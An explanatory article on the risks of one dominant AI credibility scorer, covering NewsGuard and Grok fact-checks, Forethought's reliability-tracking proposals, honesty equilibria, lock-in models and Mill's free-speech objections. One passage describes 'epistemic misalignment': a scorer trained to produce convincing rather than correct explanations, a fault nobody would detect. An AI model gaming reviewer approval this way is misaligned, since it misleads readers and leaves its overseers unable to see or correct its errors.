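# Risks of centralized AI credibility scoring

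## What credibility scores are and who issues them now

A credibility score is a number or grade that expresses how much trust a claim, an article, a news outlet or a person deserves. Fact-checkers and media-rating organizations have produced such scores by hand for years. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can read a passage and write a judgment of it, and software built on them now produces scores within seconds for anyone who asks. A scorer is the whole system behind a score: its criteria, its model or human analysts, its sources of evidence and its operator. A trust label is what the reader sees beside the content, such as a number, a colored icon or a one-sentence verdict. A scorer is centralized when one operator controls it and most readers, platforms or advertisers use its verdicts by default. Some writers want a centralized scorer to run everywhere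 people read, while others fear the consequences when it makes mistakes or someone manipulates it.

Credibility scores, and worries about them, predate today's chatbots. In August 2018 The Washington Post reported that Facebook had begun rating its users' trustworthiness on a scale from zero to one, partly to discount people who flagged stories as false only because they disagreed with them. That October the Credible Web Community Group, a discussion group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards, completed a long primer on assessing credibility. *Technological Approaches to Improving Credibility Assessment on the Web* (2018) discusses possible side effects before it proposes anything, and lists censorship first. If an outside body certifies publishers that keep to certain standards, platforms may come under pressure, perhaps through fear of liability,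 to carry only those publishers, and publishers would then need the voluntary certification to be read. The next risk listed is centralization. The group's example was a proposal by Elon Musk, possibly a joke, for a site named "Pravda" where the public would rate the truth of any article and track a score for every journalist, editor and publication. The group expected such a site to become more useful with each new user and so to end up with "monopoly power in its niche".

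### What gets scored

The W3C group defined a credibility score as a number representing credibility on a defined scale, but acknowledged that no standard scale existed, so nobody could meaningfully compare scores from two systems. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya et al., 2024), which reviewed 175 papers, found the same gap six years later. The W3C group suggested that a standard scale might measure the probability that a piece of information will not measurably mislead the people who consume it in a given setting. On that scale, 0.9 would mean roughly that nine in ten readers come away without a false belief. Measuring this would require testing readers, but the large scorers of 2026 examine texts and publishers instead.

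The sketch refers to misleading people rather than to falsehood because an untrue joke usually misleads nobody, and a badly worded true sentence can mislead many people. Aviv Ovadya, who took part in the same standards effort, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that credibility depends on the reader and the context, so nobody can fully measure it from the text alone. Using a single score for all readers means assuming that this dependence is small. Ovadya also makes that assumption, for simplicity, but warns that it will often be wrong.

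Scorers differ in what they score. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, grades single claims on its Truth-O-Meter, whose lowest ratings are Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Under Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, analysts score individual articles and broadcast episodes. NewsGuard, a New York company, scores whole outlets. Some ratings cover people, such as the ratings of US senators, governors and journalists linked from the menu above Media Bias/Fact Check's *Media News Daily* (2026).

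Some raters also use scores from one level at another, which is more reliable in some cases than in others. Ad Fontes Media computes an outlet's score from the scores of its articles. NewsGuard's browser extension shows an outlet's score beside every link to that outlet in search results and social feeds. A reader who sees a 95 next to a headline learns about the site's habits but nothing about that particular story. Those habits are a fair guide to most stories, but a poor one to the rare bad story at a good outlet or the true scoop at a bad one.

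At all four levels, a score can rate either the content or the process that produced it, a distinction drawn in the W3C Credible Web Community Group's notes on a 2019 discussion, *AMITT, Scores, ClaimReview* (2019). For example, a health department scores a restaurant's kitchen while diners score its food, and a clean kitchen can still produce dull food. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in November the social network X was testing automatic tags for posts that AI may have generated. These tags describe only the process, since whether AI generated a post does not determine whether it is accurate.

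Most outlet ratings mix process and content in one number. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, which the company last updated in April 2026, sets out nine pass-or-fail criteria with weights that add up to 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
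| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its content creators | 5 |

Sites with very different failings can get the same score. A site that conceals its owners, editors, authors and paid content but is otherwise sound gets 75, which is labeled "Generally Credible". A site that discloses all of this but never corrects errors and blurs news with opinion gets the same score and label. A site that fails only the two heaviest criteria gets 60, or "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably also lose the points for corrections and drop to 47.5, "Proceed with Caution". NewsGuard concedes that pass-or-fail marking may make its scores less precise, but argues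 that partial credit is not feasible when people rate thousands of sites. It publishes its reasons for each score in a "Nutrition Label" and asks publishers for comment before failing them on any criterion.

### How an automated scorer reaches a verdict

Srba and colleagues describe automatic assessment as two steps. Software detects credibility signals, which are small cues such as a logical fallacy or a persuasion technique, and an algorithm then combines them into a score. A scorer that checks facts needs more steps to assess a post like this invented one: "Our city halved bus fares last year and ridership doubled."

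The scorer first extracts the post's claims. Two are stated and can be checked, that the fare fell by half and that ridership doubled. A third, that the lower fare caused the increase, is only implied. The scorer also has to identify the city and the year. An error here undermines every later step, because a scorer that picks the wrong city will retrieve accurate evidence that doesn't apply to the post.

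Next, it retrieves evidence. Suppose it finds the transit agency's fare table and annual report, a local newspaper article that quotes the report, and three blogs that repeat the post. It then compares the claims with these sources. The fare table shows a cut from $2 to $1, which supports the first claim. The annual report lists 40,000 rides a day before the cut and 58,000 after it, a rise of 45%, which contradicts the second claim, as does the newspaper article. The blogs agree with the post. None of the sources provides evidence about the cause.

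Now the scorer has to weigh its sources, and Ovadya's account distinguishes two ways of doing so. An evidence chain traces a statement back to an observation or an analysis. A reputation network looks at who stands behind the statement and who vouches for them, much as Google's early ranking of web pages did. The chain reveals that the newspaper adds little to the report it quotes and that the blogs add little to the post. The network gives a transit agency more weight than an anonymous blog on the subject of bus rides. A simple rule for combining the sources is

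$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if source $i$ supports the claim and 0 if it contradicts it, and $w_i$ is the source's weight. If all five sources on ridership count equally, the three blogs win and $S$ is 0.6. Give the report a weight of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1, and $S$ falls to 0.25. The evidence is identical in both cases, and the weights alone decide whether the claim looks likely or unlikely. An LLM usually computes no such sum. It reads the retrieved pages and writes a conclusion, so the weights exist only implicitly and nobody can look them up.

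The post's individual claims are easy enough to judge. The fare cut is true, the doubling is false, and the cause is unproven. A single grade for the whole post also depends on which claim a reader takes to be the point, so "half true" and "mostly false" are both defensible.

The last step is displaying the score. The W3C group ordered the options by how much effort they require from the reader. The reader does nothing if the platform only uses the score in its ranking, where the reader never sees it. An icon beside the item, or a warning the reader must confirm before sharing, takes a little effort. Requesting the evidence behind the score takes more. The bus post's score of 0.25 can therefore lower its ranking, put an icon beside it, or trigger a warning when someone is about to share it.

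### Scorers in use in late 2026

Outlet ratings made by people are still the most developed kind of credibility score. NewsGuard (2026) reported in June that it had rated more than 36,000 news sources since 2018 and deemed 12,000 of them generally reliable. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the European Union's code of practice on disinformation, states that the ratings cover all the sources that account for 95% of online engagement with news in the US, the UK, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. Readers have to seek out the scores. In May 2026 NewsGuard charged $4.95 a month for its browser extension, though about 270 public libraries in four European countries had it free in 2025. The company also judges claims, and its *FAQ* describes a machine-readable feed of false claims, each with the evidence against it.

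Media Bias/Fact Check is a much smaller operation, but its banner advertised more than 11,000 rated sources in late November 2026. San Diego State University describes it as the work of one primary editor, Dave Van Zandt, with volunteers who help with research. The site's *Methodology*, which has applied to new reviews since January 2025, uses weighted scores for political bias and factual reliability and calls the results structured human assessments.

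The automated scorer with the most visible public use is Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI, which runs inside X. According to Basenor's *Grok on X* (2026), a company blog, an "Explain this post" feature first appeared in December 2024. Grok became free across the platform in March 2025, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), and any user could tag it in a thread to ask about a post. On March 31, 2026, Musk announced that tapping the Grok logo in the corner of any post would bring up an analysis. Grok replies in prose rather than with a number, but a reply that amounts to "this is false" is still a trust label. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that assistants of this kind explain posts and supply context as well as verify claims.

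Many people ask for such verdicts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X to Grok or the bot of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. That is about 7,000 a day, and 7.6% of everything users asked the two bots. By March 2026, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, wrote that tens of thousands of users a day were asking Grok for fact-checks, and advised against doing so during breaking news. The two counts used different methods, so they suggest growth but don't measure it. X also lets AI systems write for Community Notes, its system of crowd-written corrections, and Li and Bakker tested one there in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

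Businesses also buy ratings that readers may never see. NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies, which can use it to fine-tune their models or to build guardrails that filter content differently depending on whether it comes from trusted news sites or misinformation sites. In September, the product menu on NewsGuard's *2026 Elections Misinformation Tracker* also listed an offering for advertisers. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) covers a current lawsuit involving that business. NewsGuard's *Microsoft Copilot Case Study* (2024) presented Microsoft's chatbot as a user of its ratings, but The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that Microsoft publicly distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025 and later took down its promotion of the company. The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet with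 a grievance against NewsGuard, but even if its report is wrong, the 2024 case study doesn't show what Copilot uses now.

In June 2026 NewsGuard began using its own ratings in a new $6-a-month chatbot, which answers only from the 12,000 sources that passed. The chatbot excludes the other 24,000 from its answers rather than showing them with low scores.

### Four lines of centralization

Whether a scorer is centralized depends on who sets the criteria, who runs the model or employs the raters, whose evidence counts, and who uses the result by default. A scorer can be centralized in some of these respects and decentralized in others.

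*Consensus Credibility Scores*, from the fact-checking organization Science Feedback, combines dozens of published lists of reliable and unreliable websites from academics, journalists, Wikipedia editors and others. Science Feedback converted each list to a scale from zero to one and averaged them, which gave scores for 24,118 domains. The criteria and evidence come from many parties, and one operator calculates the scores. But that operator also has some power over the criteria, because it chooses how to convert each list. For example, the Balkan fact-checker Raskrikavanje keeps a "Red Flag" list and a "High Risk" list, and Science Feedback decided to convert the first to 0 and the second to 0.25.

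| Scorer | Criteria | Model or raters | Evidence | Default use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | One company | Its own journalists | The site's pages, other reporting, the publisher's reply | Readers opt in; its chatbot and some business customers apply the ratings for them |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | One site | One main editor, with volunteers | Published evidence that the reviewers select | Readers look ratings up |
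| Science Feedback | Many raters, plus one set of conversion rules | One operator | Many raters' lists | None; projects request the data |
| Grok on X | One company | The same company | Web pages and posts that Grok retrieves | A button on every post, which the reader must tap |

The reverse of Science Feedback's arrangement is easy to build by accident. Ten apps could each publish their own criteria under their own names but all send the text to one company's LLM. They would look like ten scorers but count as one if scorers were counted by who runs the model.

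Readers on X can choose which bot to ask for a fact-check. Renault and colleagues found that those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the opposite was true for Perplexity. A single company makes each bot, but neither bot served everyone on the platform.

The W3C group proposed centralizing only the format. If all scorers published their judgments in a common vocabulary, a browser could run several independent tools side by side, and a reader could swap one for another. ClaimReview, a format that lets search engines recognize fact-checks, already works this way. The group did not consider centralization always bad, since it thought the concentration of email among fewer providers had probably helped against spam. But it also thought it vital that independent email systems survive and still exchange messages with the large ones.

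Default use can change fastest, because it doesn't require any change to the scorer. If X replaced the Grok button with a verdict printed under every post, readers who had never asked for a check would start to receive one, even if the model, criteria and evidence stayed the same.

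## The case for one widely used automated scorer

Some researchers would welcome a credibility verdict that reaches all readers without their asking for it. The fullest argument for one is *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Design Sketches* describes five tools to help a society share information and work out what to trust. Two of them are credibility scorers. Reliability tracking rates speakers on their past statements, and provenance tracing rates claims by where they came from. Forethought wants these tools to be very widely used, and most of its argument depends on that. It doesn't ask for a monopoly, though, and it wants readers to be able to adjust the method.

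### What human fact-checkers leave unchecked

The case starts from a shortage of fact-checkers. The Duke Reporters' Lab's yearly count, *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. According to PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026), the projects operate in 116 countries, an average of fewer than four per country. The Lab's *2025 census* (2025) recorded that Meta had announced it would end its US program, which paid professionals to check posts on Facebook and Instagram. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) found that coverage fell in every topic category within a year among the 141 organizations that responded to its survey.

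Even where fact-checkers operate, they check few speakers. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) followed 1,169 state legislators in nine US states from late August 2012 to Election Day. Each state had a local PolitiFact affiliate, yet only 26 of the legislators received any rating. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) studied 55 mid-rank members of the Italian parliament. Pagella Politica, the country's leading fact-checking organization, had faulted 31 of them at least once and only 11 more than once. The median gap between negative checks was 98 days.

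Demand for fact-checks far exceeds what human fact-checkers can supply. Renault and colleagues counted about 7,000 requests a day on X in English alone, which would come to 16 a day for every fact-checking project in the world. Human checks also take time, and a correction that arrives after a post has spread misses most of the post's readers. Forethought points to the notes that bots now write on X, which may appear before a false claim goes viral.

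Fact-checkers must also choose whom to check. They favor newsworthy claims and try not to concentrate on one party, as Mattozzi and colleagues observe, so a politician's count of negative ratings partly reflects editors' choices. The same problem came up in *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see?*, a forum post about a plan to automate scoring of public figures' predictions. One reader urged choosing people almost at random, and admitted being tempted to name an opponent who would probably look bad. An automated scorer cheap enough to cover everyone would remove the need to select people.

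### From statements to a track record

Reliability tracking begins with a database of a speaker's past public statements. Software samples claims from it, dates them and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An LLM compares factual claims with primary sources and predictions with what happened later, and checks whether the speaker kept each promise on time. The scorer then combines the results into a rating for each kind of claim. It can also look for patterns by topic, such as a chief executive who is reliable about sales but habitually overpromises on release dates. A browser widget shows the ratings and a warning for speakers with bad records, and readers can open the individual judgments.

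Suppose a mayor has 200 statements on record: 120 factual claims, of which 108 (90%) are accurate; 30 predictions, of which 12 (40%) came true; and 50 promises, of which the mayor kept 15 (30%). A single grade would be 67.5%, a poor guide to any of the three. Forethought wants separate scores partly for this reason, and partly because it thinks a general reputation is easier to game. But finer breakdowns need longer records. If 36 of 40 sampled claims about transport are accurate, the mayor's true accuracy rate on transport could still be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

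Provenance tracing works on claims rather than speakers. Software splits a document into claims and tags each as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It then follows citations from source to source, building a tree that ends in original data or somebody's observation. Where an author cites nothing, the software estimates the likely source. An algorithm then scores the sources at each level, looks for circles of authors who cite one another, and adjusts for known conflicts of interest. A public repository stores the results, and anyone can endorse or dispute individual links.

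For the bus-fare post, this would automate the evidence chain that Ovadya described and find one independent source on ridership, where a simple count found five. An AI-written answer without sources would earn little trust, so AI companies would have a reason to make their systems cite sources. The weakness is that each LLM judgment builds on earlier ones. If the software gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets all five links in a chain right only about 77% of the time.

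### Costs and hard cases

Forethought estimated what such tools would cost at late-2025 prices. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word.

| Job | Assumed work | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check one post and write a note | About 1,000 tokens | $0.01 to $0.10 |
| Rate one speaker's record | Hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, at thousands of tokens each | Cents to hundreds of dollars |
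| Flag misleading rhetoric in everything one person reads in an hour | 3 million tokens | At least $1, perhaps tens or hundreds |

Forethought acknowledges that these are rough guesses. For the first, it thinks 100 tokens is probably too few and 10,000 probably too many. The range for a speaker's record seems to assume either using a cheap model or checking only a sample of the claims. Checking 10,000 claims in full could cost more than a thousand dollars at the price per token implied by the estimate for posts.

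The estimates show why a shared scorer is attractive. Checking a post once for ten cents and showing the result to its 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader. If each reader ran a private check, the total would be $1,000. Most people can't afford private checks of everything they read, as they read it.

Forethought also offers a "best guess" on how to handle claims that are hard to score. For a vague claim, it would take a weighted average over the plausible interpretations. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, had already proposed this for statements by AI systems, with more weight for the interpretations that listeners are more likely to adopt:

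$$A = \sum_i q_i a_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that a listener adopts interpretation $i$, and $a_i$ is how accurate the statement is under that interpretation. The paper's example is "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world," which is true of height but not volume. If nine in ten listeners think of height, the statement scores 0.9.

When the facts are disputed, Forethought would let readers name the sources they trust, or mark the claim as controversial. Evans and colleagues suggest judging how confident the speaker is. For example, an evaluator could fault a flat assertion about whether minimum wages reduce employment and accept a hedged one, without deciding who is right. Both approaches are sensible, but they make the scorer least useful on highly contested questions.

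Speakers could also protect their scores by making only safe, dull claims, or by deleting posts that later look wrong. Forethought would add measures of who makes interesting claims and who deletes posts. A scorer that keeps copies of posts can easily count deletions, but it's much harder to measure how interesting a claim is, and scoring that gives speakers another number to game.

Forethought expects people to be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Readers have to care enough to use the scorer, and unreliable speakers will try to discredit it or set up rivals, and some will sue. Forethought suggests using a transparent method that outsiders can audit. The worry about lawsuits is realistic, since 20.4% of the fact-checking organizations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed faced them in 2025.

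### Why honesty might spread

Forethought thinks a scorer would help readers avoid falsehoods, but that most of the benefit would come from speakers, who would lie less if they knew that lies would make them look bad. Today, a pundit whose bold prediction fails can make another, and a politician can promise the impossible because voters will forget.

Its argument relies on the idea of an equilibrium, a state that persists because nobody gains by being the only one to change. In a high-honesty equilibrium, most public statements are honest. Others disapprove of exceptions and think them worth investigating, so people usually do best by being honest. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lying is unremarkable and has few consequences, so people keep doing it. Forethought compares this to corruption, as Evans and colleagues had done earlier. Customers presumably prefer honest companies, yet corruption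 remains common in many countries, so market pressure alone may not make speakers honest either.

A small calculation shows how a scorer could matter. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. A lie gains the speaker 10 points, in money, votes or attention, and exposure costs 50. The scorer exposes a lie with probability $p$ and wrongly flags an honest speaker, at the same cost, with probability $f$. A liar can then expect $10 - 50p$ and an honest speaker $-50f$, so honesty pays when

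$$(p - f) \times 50 > 10$$

Suppose the scorer exposes 40% of lies. If it wrongly flags 5% of honest speakers, the left side is 17.5 and speakers do better by being honest. If it wrongly flags 25% of them, the left side is 7.5 and they do better by lying, even though the scorer still exposes 40% of lies, because someone who may be flagged anyway has less to lose by lying.

The two equilibria appear once the penalty for exposure depends on how common lying is. Suppose the penalty is 50 when everyone else is honest and falls in proportion to the share of honest speakers, because one more lie hardly stands out among many. With $p - f$ at 0.35, honesty is then the better choice only if more than 57% of speakers are honest. Liars have a reason to become honest above that share, and honest speakers have a reason to start lying below it. A better scorer, with $p - f$ at 0.75, would lower the tipping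 point to 27%. A society in which 40% of speakers are honest would therefore become less honest with the first scorer and more honest with the second.

Scale matters for a similar reason, since a label does a liar no harm among people who never see it. In the simple version, a liar loses 50 from full exposure. If only half the audience uses the scorer, that loss drops to 25, the left side falls to 8.75 even with the lower rate of false flags, and lying is again the better choice. Coverage matters too. A flawless scorer that checks one statement in 50 has a $p - f$ of only 0.02, so the loss from exposure would have to reach 500 before honesty became the better choice.

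An optional tool would struggle to reach that many people. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) restated Forethought's proposals on a discussion forum, where a commenter objected that browser extensions almost never spread widely. The commenter's one exception was ad blockers, which reach only about 30% of internet users. Another commenter suggested building the tools into AI assistants. Forethought also expects that most people won't seek the tools out, and one of its solutions is to integrate them into social media platforms and browsers. That would probably mean showing labels by default, from a scorer the platform's owner chooses.

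The calculation doesn't require a single operator, though, because two equally accurate scorers that each reach half the audience impose the same expected penalty on a liar as one that reaches everybody. A single scorer saves money, since two would each have to check every post. Its ratings also mean the same thing to all readers. Letting readers choose their own trusted sources gives up some of these benefits. A politician's supporters could choose sources that never fault the politician, who may worry only about losing their support.

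### Evidence from politicians

Two field experiments with human fact-checkers tested whether speakers respond to being fact-checked or to the threat of it. Nyhan and Reifler sent three letters to a randomly chosen third of the legislators in their study, warning that a bad PolitiFact rating could damage their reputations and election prospects. Another third received letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy, and the rest received nothing. PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of 1.3% of the warned legislators, compared with 2.8% of the others. The warned legislators drew no less press coverage, so they don't seem to have just spoken less. But only 27 legislators in the study had their accuracy questioned, and the difference is statistically significant in only some of the analyses, which tested only for a decrease.

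Mattozzi and colleagues tested the effect of actually being fact-checked. Each week for ten weeks in 2021, Pagella Politica published a check of an incorrect statement by a politician chosen at random from the study's group of 55, and tagged the politician on Twitter. The ten politicians it checked then made about 0.38 fewer incorrect statements a week, compared with an average of 0.67 before the checks began. The effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of the drop may have happened anyway, because politicians who had also made an incorrect statement but weren't chosen improved too, though by less than half as much.

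The politicians made about as many correct statements as before, so they were not replacing false statements with true ones. They spoke somewhat less, and a larger share of what they said was impossible to verify. This is a problem for the equilibrium argument, which treats honesty as the alternative to lying, because politicians can also be vague. Most of what they say is already impossible to fact-check. Across the three datasets in the study, only 2,257 of 62,918 statements (3.6%) were verifiable. Mattozzi and colleagues, who analyzed the data, think a shift from falsehood to vagueness is still likely to be an improvement as long as vague statements persuade people less, but they point out that voters need checkable statements to hold politicians to account.

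Neither experiment shows what constant scoring would do. Mattozzi and colleagues think the most likely explanation for their result is that each new exposure harms a politician more than the last, in which case frequent checks should deter more. Nyhan and Reifler acknowledged that politicians might become less sensitive to fact-checks if checking were common, but they expected wider checking to make politicians more careful.

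### Institutions to judge AI statements

Evans and colleagues apply similar reasoning to statements by AI systems. They want AI developers to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would test a system before release, and adjudication bodies would rule on complaints afterwards. In one version of the test, human evaluators (perhaps with AI help) and a set of benchmark AI systems each score a statement's accuracy. The statement fails if both scores are below a threshold. Evans and colleagues argue that society can hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, because checking them takes fewer resources and restricting them does less harm to free speech. Grok's verdicts are also statements by an AI system, so these bodies could judge automated scorers too.

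An earlier essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), calls for independent evaluators to publish what fraction of an AI system's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. It also argues for starting early, because people may more readily support a new method of finding the truth before they learn which of their own beliefs it contradicts. *AI for epistemics*, another Forethought article, adds that early advantages compound, since people with good reasoning tools are better at recognizing other good tools, while bad tools make it harder to find better ones. These proposals come from a small group of people, with Cotton-Barratt having worked on both *Truthful AI* and the 2026 restatement of Forethought's designs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent groups.

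The people who propose such institutions also worry about what they could become. Evans and colleagues compare a central judge of truth to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In one scenario they describe, a group gets sympathetic judges, human or AI, appointed on a politically divisive subject. Later rulings then cite the early ones as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the biased judges approved, so the original errors can persist for a long time. A body can also grow rigid without anyone intending it. And controls on AI speech could spread to people, for instance if everyone had to have a personal AI assistant vouch for what they say. The 2024 essay similarly warns that laws against blatant AI falsehoods could become a tool for political agendas. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* later named trust lock-in, in which a widely trusted tool stays dominant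 even if it doesn't deserve the trust, as the central concern for tools that track misinformation.

Evans and colleagues would reduce these risks by letting AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, including that the official judges would probably call it false. The judges would base rulings on outside evidence rather than precedent, and many rulings would remain provisional. Evans and colleagues also lean toward several judging bodies instead of one, at least at first, so that no single group can control what counts as true. But more bodies give more opportunities for capture. If each of five independent bodies had a 10% chance of capture, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was captured, but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five were. As an alternative, they suggest decentralized systems like Wikipedia or prediction markets, where people bet on what will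 turn out to be true. These might be harder to capture because they depend on many scattered participants, who can be hard to identify.

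## The cases against a single scorer

Critics oppose a single dominant scorer for different reasons. Forethought supports credibility scoring but fears that society could settle on a bad scorer and find it hard to leave. Free-speech critics, in a tradition going back to John Stuart Mill, oppose any authority that decides disputed questions for everyone, even an accurate one. Pluralists welcome automated scoring as long as readers can choose among several scorers and compare their scores.

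### Lock-in and undetected errors

In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought considers what happens once AI does most of the work of building tools for finding out what is true. Anyone who could pay for enough computing power could then build a strong tool quickly. Getting people to trust the right tools would be harder, as would making sure those tools lead toward the truth on questions where nobody can easily check the answers.

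Misinformation tracking is Forethought's main example of the trust problem. Building a good tracker currently takes editorial judgment and subject knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible organizations tend to have more of both. Their advantage in computing power is much smaller. A tracker that most people relied on to settle what is true would also have enormous influence, so misplaced trust in it would be especially harmful.

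Trust lock-in happens because people adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. This does no harm if the leading tool is good, but somebody with an agenda could build a tool that passes for neutral. Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre tool would become popular before better ones existed, and that its owner would then have a commercial reason to let it rate itself favorably and its rivals unfavorably.

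A scorer is unusually well placed to discredit its critics, because its job is to judge other sources. Suppose a newspaper finds that a popular scorer makes twice as many errors as its owner admits. Many readers will see that article with the scorer's label beside it, and if the label is bad, the people who most need the article will be the least likely to believe it. *AI for epistemics* describes a similar defense that doesn't involve AI, in which Scientology treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. It also notes that opposing forces keep such loops from running forever.

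Forethought's other main worry is "epistemic misalignment", meaning that a powerful tool steers people's beliefs away from the truth and nobody notices. To improve a scorer, developers need ground truth, an independent answer to compare its verdicts with. Where they have none, they may use a substitute, such as whether human reviewers find the scorer's explanations convincing. Training would then favor fluent, confident explanations, whether or not they were correct. The reviewers' approval would keep rising, and the developers would have no other measure that could reveal the problem. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it.

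Forethought expects this problem to be worst in conceptual research, such as philosophy, and mildest in forecasting, where people can eventually check predictions against what happened. Fact-checking falls in between, because a scorer can look up a bus fare but would find it much harder to establish how minimum wages affect employment. In a comment on *AI for epistemics*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argued that AI was speeding up fields where feedback is fast and easy to get, like mathematics and coding, while helping little with philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. If that pattern continues, scorers will improve fastest on the least disputed claims.

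Developers could ask a second AI system to check the first, but they would then need a way to check the second. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution. Reliance on AI tools could also weaken people's critical reasoning, which would make both problems worse.

### An illustration of lock-in

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how an early lead can last. Scorer A starts with 3 users and scorer B with 1. Each newcomer picks a scorer with probability proportional to its current number of users, and nobody leaves. The fifth user therefore picks A with probability 3/4. If that happens, A has 4 of the 5 users, and the sixth user picks A with probability 4/5. If the fifth user picks B instead, the sixth picks A with probability 3/5.

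Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. As more users arrive, B's share moves less and less and settles at some value $s$, which differs from one run to the next. The probability that it settles above a given level $x$ is

$$P(s > x) = (1 - x)^3$$

For a majority, $x$ is 1/2 and the probability is 1/8, or 12.5%. The formula does not include quality, so B's chances are the same however good or bad it is.

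Starting late puts a scorer at a greater disadvantage than starting small. If A has 30 users and B has 10, the ratio is the same as when A has three and B has one, but B's chance of ending with a majority falls to about one in 1,900, because the few lucky choices that could transform a market of four users have little effect on a market of forty.

The model doesn't usually produce a monopoly. B ends with a quarter of the users on average, and A ends with more than 95% in only about one run in seven. A monopoly becomes certain if popularity influences newcomers more strongly, for instance if they choose in proportion to the square of each scorer's user count. That could happen if the leading scorer also recommended itself to newcomers.

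The most important assumption is that newcomers can't tell which scorer is better. Suppose B is better and some newcomers notice, so that each of B's users attracts 10% more newcomers than each of A's. B is certain to overtake A eventually, but if both grow at their average rates, B doesn't catch up until the two have about 354,000 users in total. If each of B's users attracts 50% more newcomers, B catches up when the two have only 54 users in total.

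Lock-in therefore depends heavily on how easily people can see a scorer's quality, which is why Forethought wants open tools that outsiders can audit. For the same reason, organizations with less money but better incentives could publish evaluations of scorers instead of building their own. This might cost less and would push the larger companies to improve.

### Mill's argument and the free-speech critics

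The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody is entitled to silence an opinion, because the people who want to suppress it may be wrong. He called it an assumption of infallibility to settle a question for everyone else without letting them hear the opposing arguments, though he didn't object to people feeling certain of their own views.

Mill argued that people may act on a belief because others have had every chance to refute it and have failed, so forbidding challenges takes away the reason for relying on it. Even Newton's physics, he wrote, would deserve less confidence if nobody could question it. He was answering the objection that governments already impose taxes and fight wars on the basis of fallible judgments, and so should also be able to forbid opinions they judge to be false and dangerous.

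He gave three further reasons for letting people hear opinions that seem false. A mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth. A true belief that nobody contests becomes a prejudice, which people hold without understanding the grounds for it. In time, they may also forget what it means. The last two reasons would apply even to a scorer that never made a mistake. Readers who see "false" beside a claim and stop there don't learn why it is false, so they can't defend the truth when someone challenges it.

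Mill argued that a judge of harm would have to be just as infallible as a judge of truth, because people disagree about which opinions are harmful. His argument also applies to an operator who might defend its scorer by saying it rates harm and not truth.

It's less clear that Mill's argument applies to labels, since a label doesn't silence anyone. Full Fact, a British charity, makes this point about fact-checking in *In a ‘misinformation’ age, we need to know what the fact is*, describing it as creating "more speech, not less". NewsGuard likewise says it informs readers and doesn't censor, although low-rated publishers from across the political spectrum have accused it of censorship. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, has gone to court over government action against NewsGuard's ratings. It says some low-rated conservative sites wanted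 the government to censor the ratings. Mill's argument would protect the scorer in that dispute, since a rating is also an opinion.

FIRE's lawyer Ari Cohn also argues, as Reason reports, that a private organization like NewsGuard can't violate the First Amendment. That answers the legal charge, but Mill denied that either governments or the public had any right to coerce opinion, and he thought such coercion was worse when most people agreed with it.

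How far Mill's argument applies depends on what a platform does with the score. If the platform puts an icon beside a post, readers can still see the post and consider what it says. If it lowers the post's ranking, fewer people see it. NewsGuard's chatbot leaves out 24,000 outlets, though its users can still read them elsewhere. If every major platform and chatbot used the same scorer to filter content, people would have few other places to find what was filtered out. That would come close to what Mill opposed, even if no law required it.

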